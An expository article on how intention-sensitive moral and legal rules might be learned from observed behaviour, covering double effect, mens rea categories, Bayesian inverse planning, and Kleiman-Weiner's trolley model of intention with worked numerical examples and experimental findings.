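# Learning intention-sensitive moral rules by inferring what people meant to do

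## Why the same observed harm can fall under different rules

An intention-sensitive rule is a moral or legal rule under which the judgement of a harmful act depends on the agent's state of mind. The same damage may count as a crime if the agent aimed at it, as a regrettable side effect if the agent expected it but acted for some other reason, and as bad luck if the agent had no idea it would happen. Because aims and beliefs cannot be observed, a learner who sees only other people's conduct must infer what they meant to do from what they did, and then work out which rule applies to which intention. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists have modelled both steps, and psychologists have compared some of these models with human judgements.

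Suppose a workshop is filling with floodwater, and a worker turns a valve that diverts the water into a store room, where it ruins a colleague's goods. An observer could record the water level, the worker's walk to the valve, the turn, and the state of the store room afterwards. Such a record, which includes states and actions but not beliefs or aims, is called a trace. The worker is the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour a learner watches to learn a rule.

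The same trace is consistent with three explanations. The worker may have wanted the goods ruined and used the flood as an excuse. He may have known the goods were there and regretted losing them, but decided that the machines in the workshop mattered more. Or he may have believed that the store room was empty.

### Three kinds of harm

Intended harm is harm the agent aimed at, either as a goal or as a means to one. A worker who ruins the stock so that his colleague will lose a contract to him intends the ruin, even if he bears the colleague no grudge. Merely foreseen harm, also called a side effect, is harm the agent expected but did not aim at. Accidental harm is harm the agent neither aimed at nor expected. Intended and merely foreseen harm differ in plan structure, meaning which steps and outcomes serve which goals in the agent's plan. The agent may be equally sure of the result in both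 cases.

The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm that a person intends from harm that they only foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a man may kill an attacker provided he intends to save his own life and not to kill. A standard modern example compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who hits a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Even if both are certain to kill the same number, the doctrine forbids the terror bombing and can permit the tactical bombing. It permits foreseen harm only if the good at stake is in proportion to the harm, and on plausible versions the agent must also look for less harmful options. The doctrine therefore does not excuse a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose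 of morphine, even if she only foresaw the death.

Criminal law draws finer distinctions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person causes a result purposely if causing it is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is aware that it is "practically certain". He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he fails to notice such a risk when he should have. A mistake of fact is a defence when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. The worker who thought the store room was empty has a defence to any charge that requires purpose or knowledge, though he may still have been negligent if he should have looked.

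Suppose the workshop has a rule that nobody may set out to ruin a colleague's goods. Under the same rule, anyone who knowingly sacrifices them must pay, unless the sacrifice averted a clearly larger loss, and anyone who did not know they were there owes nothing. If the workshop was full of expensive machines, the verdict depends on whether the worker wanted the ruin or merely accepted it. If the workshop was almost empty, he is at fault whether he wanted the ruin or accepted it, so the verdict depends on whether he knew the goods were there. A learner who cannot tell these three kinds of worker apart will misapply the rule in one situation or the other.

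English law has a rule roughly like this. The *Criminal Damage Act 1971* makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly destroy or damage another person's property without lawful excuse. According to *Criminal Damage*, a guide on the legal site e-lawresources, a person is reckless about a result when he is aware of a risk that it will occur and the risk is unreasonable to take in the circumstances known to him. By contrast, a rule that people must pay for whatever they damage requires no knowledge of anyone's mind, so a learner could learn it directly from the trace.

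People draw similar distinctions in ordinary moral judgement. In an example from Young and Saxe (2011), people generally forgive a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his partner, but condemn one who aims at his partner. People also judge harm as worse when it is a necessary means to a greater good than when it is a side effect. Cushman and Young (2011) found that this distinction also affects how people represent non-moral events, and that it influences moral judgement by affecting what people think the agent intended. If they are right, a learner of moral rules can infer intentions using a general understanding of plans, without a separate method for moral cases.

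However, how much intention matters depends on the kind of moral judgement. Cushman (2008) found in *Crime and punishment* that judgements of wrongness rest mainly on what the agent wanted and believed, while judgements of blame and punishment also depend on the harm the agent caused. A review by Kupfer and colleagues (2026), *Mental states*, describes the same variation across wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and judgements of character. Punishments are easy to observe, but because they depend on both intention and harm, someone who tries to learn moral rules from punishments alone may underestimate how much intention counts towards wrongness.

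### Three learning tasks

A learner who already knows the rule only has to infer what the person intended. A jury is in this position when the law is clear but the parties dispute what the defendant knew.

The task is different when the learner knows the intentions but not the rule. Suppose each of the three workers has said frankly what he had in mind, and the learner then sees the foreman dismiss the malicious worker, bill the one who knew, and leave the ignorant one alone. From enough cases like these, the learner could recover the workshop's rule without having to infer anyone's intentions. The difficulty is getting descriptions of intentions that don't depend on moral judgments. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a possible bias in the distinction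 between means and side effects. Kupfer and colleagues describe a related habit of inferring a bad state of mind from a bad outcome. A witness who says "he did it on purpose" may therefore already be expressing the moral verdict that the learner is trying to explain.

Often the learner knows neither the person's intention nor the rule, and must infer both together. If the foreman lets the worker off, it may be because the worker knowingly sacrificed goods in an emergency and the rule excuses that, or because the rule condemns it but the worker acted unknowingly. What the verdict implies about the rule therefore depends on what the learner assumes the worker knew.

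*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues) studies this ambiguity using runaway trolley cases. In one case, two strangers stand on the main track and the agent's brother stands on a side track. The agent diverts the trolley, which saves the strangers and kills her brother. She may follow the norm that all lives count equally, or she may have wanted her brother dead. The model infers intentions, desires and norms together, calculating the probability of each combination given what the agent did.

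### Inverse planning

All three tasks need an account of how minds produce behaviour. Inverse planning provides one by treating the observed person as a planner and inferring which goals and beliefs would have led that planner to act as the person did.

It is easiest to start in the forward direction. A planner has desires, which determine how good each outcome would be, and beliefs, which determine what outcome the planner expects from each action. Together they give every available action a value, namely the good that the planner expects from it minus its cost. An ideal planner always takes the action with the highest value. Real people slip and hesitate, so the models usually assume a softmax choice rule, under which better actions are more likely in proportion to the exponential of their scaled value:

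P(action | beliefs, desires) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions]

The number β measures how reliably the planner picks the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. Suppose the worker can turn the valve or leave it alone, turning it is better by 1.5 units of value, and β is 2. The odds in favour of turning it are then exp(2 × 1.5) to 1, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.95.

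To go backwards, the observer needs Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis about the planner's beliefs and desires has a prior, its probability before the evidence. It also has a likelihood, the probability of the observed action if the hypothesis is true, and this is the number that the softmax rule delivers. The posterior is the hypothesis's probability afterwards:

P(hypothesis | action) = P(action | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ [the sum of the same product over all hypotheses]

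When the hypotheses combine beliefs with desires, this method is called Bayesian theory of mind. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, illustrate it with a colleague who walks towards the office kitchen carrying a mug. An observer can infer that she wants coffee and believes there is some, even when the observer knows that the coffee has just run out. They also note that the sum in Bayes' rule runs over every combination of beliefs and desires under consideration, so it soon becomes too large to compute exactly.

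The best-known early statement of the approach is Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), which followed the same team's conference paper *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. In the main test of goal inference, 16 participants watched animated "aliens" move through simple mazes and rated how likely each of three marked goals was at various points along the path. The best inverse planning model, which allowed for occasional changes of goal, correlated with the average ratings at 0.97. A rule of thumb based only on the latest step did almost as well, at 0.96, because the two made similar predictions on most trials. Their predictions differed on paths whose latest steps fitted two goals equally well while the earlier steps favoured one. On those paths, people took the earlier steps into account, as the planning model did.

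Two features of this work apply directly to the valve. While an alien's path was essentially the shortest route to two goals at once, people gave both goals similar probabilities, and they settled on one only when the alien took a step that suited it better. Baker and colleagues call the problem of inferring mental states from behaviour "ill-posed" because different mental states can produce the same behaviour, so the observer needs strong prior assumptions about what people want.

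To keep the computation manageable, the model also assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, so its beliefs always match the facts. The model could be used to infer whether a worker wanted the goods ruined, but it could not represent an accident caused by his false belief that the store room was empty. Baker and colleagues sketched an extension to uncertain beliefs and left it for later work.

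### What the turn of the valve reveals

With beliefs included, the three readings of the valve case become the hypotheses of malice, foresight and ignorance. Suppose the observer starts by giving them probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. The low probability of malice is consistent with the trolley model, in which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues matched people's answers by assuming that agents rarely want anyone dead.

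Suppose also that turning the valve made sense under every hypothesis, so that the act has a probability of 0.95 under each. The malicious worker ruins the goods, as he wanted. The worker with foresight saves machines that he values more than the goods, and the ignorant worker saves the machines without knowing of any harm this does.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
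|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| Foresight | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 | 0.45 |
| Ignorance | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.4750 | 0.50 |

The products add up to 0.95, and dividing each by that sum gives a posterior equal to the prior. The observer has watched the whole event and learned nothing about which of the three workers this is. Any likelihood that the hypotheses share cancels out in this way, whatever its value, so a suspicious observer who starts with 0.30 for malice also ends with 0.30.

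The likelihoods would not be exactly equal, because the malicious worker gains more from the flood than the others do and so should be more likely to turn the valve. The difference barely changes the posterior, because turning the valve was sensible anyway and his probability of doing it was already close to 1. If the advantage of turning the valve rises from 1.5 units to 2.5 for him alone, with β still at 2, his likelihood rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and the posterior for malice rises from 0.05 to about 0.052.

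Working models also have trouble inferring intentions from behaviour. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) describe animations in which a robot shares a kitchen with a walking cube of cheese. Each may want to stand on a coloured tile, and the robot may also want to help the cheese, hinder it, or neither. In one animation, they programmed the robot to be helpful, but the cheese reached its tile by itself. The inverse planner, which started with equal probabilities, could not determine whether the robot was helpful or indifferent. In another, the robot moves onto the green tile and blocks the cheese. A viewer cannot tell whether the robot meant to block the cheese, which would make the harm intended, or simply wanted the tile, which would make the harm a side effect.

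We can't tell from the turn of the valve alone whether the person intended the harm, foresaw it or didn't know it would happen. Other evidence might distinguish these cases, such as whether the person had a clear view into the store room or tried to move the goods first.

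## A trolley model that separates intended harm from side effects

An observer who knew all of a person's beliefs and desires would still have to work out which effects of an act the person intended. One worker might ruin the goods to win his colleague's contract, while another ruins them as a side effect of saving the machines. They may be equally sure that the goods will be ruined and equally sorry about it, but only the first intends to ruin them.

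Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a way to compute this difference in their 2015 trolley model. Besides belief and desire, the model includes intention, which earlier inverse planning models had left out. They follow the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats an intention as a plan that a person has committed to. Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, extends the model and includes one of Bratman's examples, in which a person can want a milkshake and also want to diet, but cannot intend to do both.

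### Influence diagrams and foreseen outcomes

The model represents a decision as an influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Rectangles stand for the agent's decisions, circles for events, and diamonds for how good or bad the events are for her. In the side track case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Arrows lead from her decision to the track the trolley takes, and then to whom it hits, whom it kills, and what each death or survival is worth to her.

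A policy is a choice for every decision in the diagram. Its expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability under that policy:

EU(policy) = the sum over all outcomes of P(outcome | policy) × U(outcome)

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility. In the paper's example, the survival of the five is worth 5 to the agent and the man's death is worth −1, so throwing the switch yields 4. Doing nothing yields −4, the sum of −5 for the five deaths and 1 for the man's survival. The act of throwing a switch has a small negative utility of its own, but not enough to matter here, so the optimal policy is to throw it.

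The next step is to find what the agent expects to happen if she follows this policy. The model uses a single course of events, called the best foreseen outcome:

F = the outcome with the highest value of U(outcome) × P(outcome | optimal policy)

Nothing is uncertain on the side track, so F is that the trolley turns, the man dies and the five live. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues defined F as a single course of events because efficient planning algorithms often plan for the most likely states and replan if something else happens.

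### The test for intention

The best foreseen outcome includes both what the agent is trying to achieve and what she is willing to put up with. To separate them, the model uses a test common in theories of causation, which checks whether an effect would have occurred without its supposed cause. Here the effect is the agent's choice, and the test identifies which foreseen events that choice depended on.

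An intention is a set of nodes, with the values they take in the best foreseen outcome, whose removal from the diagram changes the optimal policy. The set is minimal, so removing only some of its nodes would not change the policy.

When the man is on the side track, the agent would have the same reason to throw the switch, saving five people, even if the nodes for hitting and killing him were removed, so his death is a side effect. If the nodes for the five were removed instead, throwing the switch would only kill the man and she would not do it, so she intends to save the five.

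The effect of "removing" a node on the events that depend on it is unclear. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, calls the wording a little ambiguous. In his version, the node stays in the diagram but cannot take its foreseen value, and its effects change accordingly. Kleiman-Weiner's thesis describes nodes as "fixed" rather than removed. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a rival test that guarantees the outcome under a different action. Ashton's version gives the same answers as the original on the three tracks discussed here.

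### The loop track and the side-side track

In the loop track case, the side track rejoins the main track ahead of the five people. The trolley will still kill them unless it hits the man on the loop, whose body will stop it. As before, throwing the switch saves five people and kills one.

If the trolley missed the man, it would continue around the loop and kill the five, so the agent would have no reason to throw the switch. She therefore intends the trolley to hit him. But if the trolley hit him and stopped, and he survived, the five would still be safe and she would still throw the switch, so she does not intend to kill him.

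People judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop track than on the side track. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take this result from earlier work by the legal scholar John Mikhail. Because the same number of people die in both cases, they suggest that the intention to hit the man could explain the difference. This explanation works only if being hit by a trolley counts as a harm in itself, since the model does not treat the death as intended in either case.

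The side-side track case shows why the model has to account for an agent's whole plan. One person stands on the main track and five stand on the side track, but a second switch further along can divert the trolley onto an empty track. Throwing only the first switch would send the trolley away from the one person and towards the five. Throwing it makes sense for a well-meaning agent only if she also plans to throw the second switch so that nobody dies.

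The optimal policy here is to throw both switches, and the test shows why she makes each decision. If nobody were on the main track, she wouldn't throw the first switch. If nobody were on the side track, she would throw only the first switch, because each throw carries a small penalty. She therefore intends to save both the one person on the main track and the five on the side track. An observer who arrives after the first throw but before the second sees only a trolley heading for five people, and has to infer the rest of her plan before judging what she has done.

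### Agents with more than one reason

Requiring the set to be minimal matters when an agent has several reasons to act. In the valve case, suppose that turning the valve itself has a value of −0.2 for each worker. The malicious worker values saving the machines at 1.7 and ruining the goods at 1. The worker with foresight values saving the machines at 2.2 and ruining the goods at −0.5. The ignorant worker values saving the machines at 1.7 and doesn't expect the goods to be ruined. The table gives the advantage of turning the valve over leaving it alone, first with the full diagram and then with parts of it removed.

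| Worker | Full diagram | Without the ruin | Without the machines | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Foresight | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Ignorance | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The malicious worker would turn the valve just to save the machines or just to ruin the goods, and he leaves it untouched only when it would do neither. The smallest set of outcomes whose removal changes his policy therefore contains both, so he intends both. The worker with foresight would not turn the valve if doing so didn't save the machines, and he would be more willing to turn it if it didn't ruin the goods, so the ruin is a side effect.

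A test that removed one outcome at a time would miss the malicious worker's intention. Ashton illustrates this problem with a plane owner who holds two insurance policies and plants a bomb on his own plane. Either payout would be reason enough, so he would still plant the bomb if one were removed, and testing each payout separately would lead to the conclusion that he intended neither.

The definition can also classify a harm as a side effect even when the agent welcomes it. If the ruin were worth only 0.1 to the malicious worker, the ruin alone would not justify turning the valve. His choice would then depend only on the machines, and the ruin would be a bonus. The definition leaves open whether a moral rule should treat him more like the other two workers.

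### Inferring intentions, desires and norms together

So far the observer has known what the agent wants. In practice an observer must infer this too, along with any norm that the agent is following. The model does so with Bayes' rule:

P(intention, desires, norm | action) = P(action | intention) × P(intention | desires, norm) × P(desires, norm) ÷ P(action)

The likelihood is P(action | intention), and the observer's prior is P(desires, norm). The middle term, P(intention | desires, norm), comes from planning. The desires and norm complete the influence diagram, and the test for intention then identifies what an agent with those desires and that norm would intend.

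The prior gives the agent a 0.1 probability of wanting to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, for each track separately, there is a 0.05 probability that she wants the people on it dead. These low probabilities express a presumption of good aims, which Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) studied on its own. The agent has a 0.55 probability of following a norm that loved ones matter more, in which case her brother counts as much as 30 strangers. Otherwise she counts all lives equally. The model also multiplies the value of each track by a random amount to allow for errors of perception and judgement.

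Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues estimate the posterior by rejection sampling because the overall probability of the action has no simple formula. The computer draws a set of desires and a norm from the prior, builds the corresponding influence diagram, and works out what an agent with those desires and that norm would do. It keeps the sample if the simulated agent would act as the real one did, and otherwise discards it. After many repetitions, the proportion of kept samples with a given intention, desire or norm approximates its posterior probability.

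In the case described earlier, two strangers are on the main track, the agent's brother is on the side track, and she throws the switch. The numbers can be worked out by hand if we ignore the small cost of the switch and draw the random multipliers from an exponential distribution. Out of 1,000 simulated agents, the expected numbers are roughly these:

| Norm | Wants her brother dead | Agents drawn | Agents who throw the switch |
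|---|---|---|---|
| All lives count equally | No | 385 | 244 |
| All lives count equally | Yes | 65 | 35 |
| Loved ones matter more | No | 470 | 28 |
| Loved ones matter more | Yes | 80 | 76 |

About 380 agents throw the switch. Among them, the share who count all lives equally rises from 45% to 73%, and the share who want the brother dead doubles from 14.5% to 29%. Unlike turning the valve, throwing the switch gives the observer evidence about the agent's motives, because a kind person who puts her family first would rarely do it. The observer still can't rule out either equal concern for all lives or a wish for the brother's death.

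The table also shows that more than two thirds of the agents who throw the switch and want the brother dead follow the norm that loved ones matter more. This oddity in the prior arises because the model multiplies the value of the brother's life by 30 even when that value is negative. An agent who follows that norm and hates her brother therefore wants him dead 30 times as strongly as she would a stranger.

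### The experiment

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each read stories in which Hank throws a switch that sends a trolley onto a side track. Across 11 configurations, the tracks held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, and at least one track always held a single person. Participants answered yes or no to three questions: whether it was morally permissible to throw the switch, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They then used a slider to show whether Hank more likely believed that all lives should be valued equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

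To predict the answers on permissibility, the model combines the inferred intention to harm with the number of lives at stake. If s(x) stands for 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the formula with the published parameters is:

Permissibility = 0.8 × s(7 × (0.3 − P(intent to harm))) + 0.2 × s(0.3 × (lives saved − lives lost))

Intention affects the score in this formula much more than the number of people killed or saved. An act that saves five people and kills one scores about 0.80 if the probability that the harm was intended is 0.1. Raising that probability to 0.5 lowers the score to 0.31. If the probability stays at 0.1 but the act kills five and saves one, the score falls only to 0.69.

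Participants found throwing the switch more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer, and less permissible when it killed Hank's brother. In every configuration, they were more likely to think that Hank meant to save people than that he meant to kill. They inferred an intention to kill most often when he saved no more lives than he took, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. When he saved his brother, they inferred that he put loved ones first, and this inference was stronger the more strangers he killed.

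The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97. Its five adjustable parameters were the two probabilities of wanting people dead, the probability of the family norm, the weight on the brother, and the weight on intention in the permissibility formula. A version with three of them still reached 0.95.

### How much the fit supports the definition

These correlations are high partly because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted the parameters to the same answers. The paper reports no test on answers held back from the fitting. The five parameters also do not include the constants in the permissibility formula, such as the 7 and the 0.3.

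A more serious limitation is that all 11 configurations had the side track layout, where nobody's death helps to save anyone else. An agent could want a death for its own sake but never need one as a means. Participants who thought that Hank meant to kill were therefore inferring malice from a bad trade, such as killing five strangers to save one. The experiment supports the model's account of that inference, but it provides little evidence on whether people separate means from side effects as the definition does. For the loop track, the paper relies on the published finding that people judge throwing the switch less permissible, and it reports no new data on the side-side track.

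The stories also gave participants most of the facts that an observer of real conduct would have to discover, including who was on each track, where the trolley would go and what Hank could do. The model likewise starts from a finished diagram and infers only the values and norms attached to it. It could represent an agent with false beliefs if given the right diagram, but the experiment did not test whether people can infer such a diagram.

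Kleiman-Weiner's thesis fills some of these gaps. A repeat of the side track study, with 202 participants, added cases in which the agent leaves the switch alone. In a study of the side-side track, 198 participants were told that the second switch had a 0%, 40%, 90% or 100% chance of being broken. They judged throwing the first switch less permissible the more deaths it could be expected to cause. Participants who thought the agent did not mean to kill also thought she planned to throw the second switch, which supports the claim that people infer whole plans.

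In another study, 245 participants judged the owner of a train company who had expensive equipment on one of the tracks. When he saved one person and the equipment but five people died, participants tended to infer that he wanted to save the equipment, not that he wanted to save the one person or kill the five. The obvious selfish motive made the other two explanations less necessary.

The thesis also revised the permissibility model so that an act is wrong if the agent meant harm, did not mean to help, or failed to keep the harm as small as possible. Across the three studies, the new version correlated with the answers at 0.95 using four parameters. When Kleiman-Weiner repeatedly fitted it to half the data and tested it on the other half, the correlation was 0.94. A rival model that added up surface features, such as the number of people on each track, reached 0.71 despite having 96 parameters.

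This largely resolves the worry about overfitting but not the one about means and side effects, because the held-back cases came from the same three designs and none required a death to save someone. The thesis again relies on earlier research for the loop track, including a 2008 study by Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues in which people judged the agent's act more intentional there than on the side track.

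### Risks that drop out of the plan

When the agent is unsure what will happen, the best foreseen outcome can leave out a likely harm. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 60% chance that the store room contains goods. Saving the machines is worth 2 to him and ruining any goods is a loss of 1, so turning the valve is worthwhile. The outcome without ruin scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the outcome with ruin scores (2 − 1) × 0.6 = 0.6. The best foreseen outcome therefore contains no ruin, even though he thinks ruin is more likely than not. With these values, it would include ruin only if the probability of ruin exceeded two thirds.

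The formula gives even worse results when every outcome is bad. If a policy leads to a loss of 1 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 2 with probability 0.1, the products are −0.9 and −0.2. Since −0.2 is higher, the formula selects the worse and less likely outcome as the "best" foreseen one.

Some optimism in the definition is justified. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a doctor who performs a dangerous operation on a cancer patient, who then dies. The doctor did not intend the death, but a definition that picked the most likely result might imply that he did. The paper suggests that "hopes" may be a better word than "intends" when success is unlikely. But to recognise recklessness, a learner needs a record of the bad outcomes that the agent thought possible, which a single hopeful course of events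 doesn't provide.

The model may need another category for side effects that are certain to happen. In Ashton's main example, the owner of a plane blows it up for the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. Removing the deaths would not change his plan, so the model classes them as unintended. In England and Wales, a jury can still find the intention needed for murder, in this case called oblique intent, if death was virtually certain and the defendant realised it.

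Ashton adds oblique intent to the model with a probability threshold. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it is likely enough given the act, or likely enough given that the intended result comes about. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of going off, because if it goes off and the owner collects his money, the passengers will certainly be dead. Neither condition requires the observer to know what the agent wanted beyond the intended result.

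### Hitting without killing

The claim that the agent on the loop track intends to hit the man but not to kill him depends on having separate nodes for the two events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a closely related definition. The agent intends only the hit if one variable represents the trolley hitting the man and another represents his death. If the model instead has a single variable for his death, and the trolley stops because of it, she intends the death. They think the single variable is appropriate if she cannot imagine hitting him without killing him, and they conclude that intention depends on the choice of model.

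Another example shows that the problem is not limited to trolley cases. A student studies for an exam because she wants good grades and the job they will bring, and either would be reason enough. In the simplest model, she intends the grades but not the job, since fixing the grades also fixes the job. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that comes with good grades means that she intends both, even though nothing about the student has changed.

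If the model's nodes are fine-grained enough, almost any harmful means can be reclassified as a side effect. A terror bomber needs the enemy to believe that civilians have died, so his plan would work just as well if they only appeared to die. The worker who wants his colleague's contract needs the stock to be unavailable on delivery day, and wouldn't mind if it recovered the next morning. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because some harms seem too close to the chosen means to count as side effects.

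The separation is not entirely arbitrary, though, because the loop track plan would have worked equally well if the man had been hit and survived. An agent who wanted him dead would not yet have achieved her aim, while an agent who only wanted to stop the trolley would be relieved. If he jumped clear in time, however, the second agent would have lost her means of saving the five. On the side track, she could be glad that he got away.

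So "intended to hit but not to kill" may accurately describe the agent's plan. But neither the 2015 paper nor the thesis asked participants about hitting and killing separately on the loop track, so their experiments don't show whether people see her that way. The description also doesn't settle how a moral rule should classify the death. If a rule against intended killing used this description, it would never apply to the loop track, yet most people who object to the loop switch probably object to more than the collision.

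Ashton's threshold does not solve this problem. On the loop track, the man is nearly certain to die if the trolley hits him, so the agent obliquely intends his death. But on the side track, his death is also nearly certain if the agent turns the trolley, so she obliquely intends it there too, and the threshold fails to distinguish the two cases. Merging the hit and the death into one node works better. The merged event stops the trolley on the loop track, so it is intended there. On the side track it remains a side effect, because the agent would turn the trolley even without it.

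To use that solution, a learner would need a principle for deciding which events to merge. One candidate, suggested by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, depends on which events the agent can imagine happening separately. But that is a fact about her mind and does not appear in the trace, so the learner would have to infer which events she sees as separate as well as what she wants.

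## How observers guess the aim of an act with a good and a bad effect

The trolley model matched people's answers partly because it assumed that agents rarely want anyone dead. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie tested whether people make the same assumption. They begin with a student who raises her hand in class. This signals that she wants to speak, but it may also catch the eye of someone behind her and hit a classmate who has just stood up. Her movement would look the same whichever effect she intended, yet most onlookers assume at once that she meant to signal.

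The side track case is ambiguous in the same way. Its causal structure is clear, since throwing the switch turns the trolley, which saves five people and kills one. But two plan structures fit it. The agent may have meant to save the five, with the death as a side effect, or to kill the one, with the rescue as a side effect. Levine and colleagues propose that people choose between these using a good-intention prior, which presumes that an agent whose act has a good and a bad effect aimed at the good one. Evidence of malice can overturn this presumption. Mikhail had suggested the idea years earlier, by analogy with the presumption of innocence, and other theories of moral judgement had relied on a similar but untested assumption.

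### Hank, Joe and Mark

In the first experiment, 169 adults each read one of three versions of the side track story. In one, nothing hints at Hank's aim. In another, Joe recognises the five men as people he cares about deeply and thinks this is his chance to save them. In the third, Mark recognises the man on the side track as someone he hates and thinks this is his chance to kill him. Participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible. They also chose whether the agent threw it to save the men on the main track or to kill the man on the side track. Another 165 adults read versions with the numbers reversed, so that the agent saved one man and killed five.

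| Agent | Five saved, one killed: aimed to save | Five saved, one killed: permissible | One saved, five killed: aimed to save | One saved, five killed: permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hank (no aim stated) | 98.3% | 71.7% | 94.7% | 29.8% |
| Joe (good aim stated) | 98.1% | 77.8% | 98.0% | 35.3% |
| Mark (bad aim stated) | 32.7% | 49.1% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Participants knew nothing about Hank's aim, but they answered as if they had read Joe's thoughts. To measure the similarity, Levine and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. When five were saved, the answers about Hank's aim were about 15 times as probable under the hypothesis that people treat Hank like Joe as under the hypothesis that Joe's results don't help predict Hank's.

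When throwing a switch saves five people and kills one, the outcome is already some evidence of a good aim. Someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would have left the switch alone, and someone with a grudge could have acted on it only if his enemy happened to be on the side track. When throwing the switch instead saves one person and kills five, observers lose this evidence, and if anything the act looks malicious. Even so, 54 of 57 participants said that Hank threw the switch to save the one man.

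The answers about Mark are harder to interpret. When he saved five, almost a third of participants said he acted to save them, although they had just read that he wanted to kill the other man. They may have thought he had both aims, like the malicious worker who would turn the valve either to save the machines or to ruin the goods, but the question made them pick one. The share fell to 17.5% when Mark saved only one man, which fits this explanation, because saving one life is a weak reason for an act that kills five.

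The table also shows that moral verdicts can be a poor guide to the intentions people infer. With the numbers reversed, nearly everyone credited Hank with a good aim, but fewer than a third thought his act permissible. A learner who inferred from their disapproval that they thought Hank meant to kill would be wrong.

### The presumption in children

Levine and colleagues also showed children aged three to six an animation in which a squirrel is about to eat five children's cookies. A girl called Sally puts up a gate, knowing that the squirrel will eat another child's cookie instead. In one version, Sally doesn't know any of the children. In another, she likes the five and wants to protect them. In a third, she dislikes the other child and wants that child to be sad.

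When asked whether Sally made the one child sad on purpose, 66% of the children said no if they knew nothing about her aim, 60% if she wanted to help the five, and 14% if she wanted the one to be sad. In the same order, 60%, 72% and 22% said she should have used the gate. Like the adults, the children judged the unexplained act much as they judged the well-meant one.

The children's results are weaker evidence of a presumption than the adults' results. Only 33 of the 50 children who knew nothing about Sally's aim said that she had not upset the child on purpose. Of those who had heard that she wanted to protect her friends, 40% still said that she had upset the child on purpose. Some may have understood "on purpose" to include an effect that Sally knew about and accepted, in which case their answers don't show what they thought her aim was.

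Levine and colleagues leave open whether the presumption is innate or learned. People could learn it from simpler acts with only one notable effect, such as plain cases of helping or hindering, and then apply it to acts with mixed effects. A learner who only watches behaviour could do the same by using the clear cases to estimate how often people aim at harm. The estimate would depend on whom the learner had watched. Levine and colleagues note that the children they tested mostly came from stable, non-violent homes, and that more exposure to deliberate harm might change the presumption.

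Adults' presumptions also vary with the agent. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a driver causes an accident while speeding home to hide either cocaine or an anniversary gift from his family. People attributed worse states of mind, such as recklessness or selfishness, to the driver hiding cocaine. In another study in their review, participants attributed more intention to wrongdoers from a rival political or racial group than to members of their own group, given identical information. A learner who relies on such observers would pick up their prejudices along with their knowledge of people.

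### Choosing one aim or judging each separately

The reversed story resembles cases in the 2015 trolley study, where Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked separate yes-or-no questions about saving and killing. Their participants were more suspicious of Hank when he saved no more people than he killed, but Levine and colleagues found hardly any suspicion of him in such a case.

The forced choice could explain at least part of the difference. Participants choose the aim they find more likely, but don't indicate how much more likely they find it. Suppose that before Hank acts, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that he has a special attachment to the one man, a 2% chance that he wants the five dead, and an 88% chance that he has neither motive. Suppose also that with either motive he would throw the switch with a probability of 0.95, and that with neither he would do so only by a panicked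 misjudgement, with a probability of 0.05.

| Hank's motive | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached to the one man | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Wants the five dead | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The observer now thinks malice is six times as likely as before. But if the panicked Hank was also trying to save someone, the probability of a good aim is still 0.88. Everyone who reasoned this way would choose "to save the one man", so the survey would record no suspicion.

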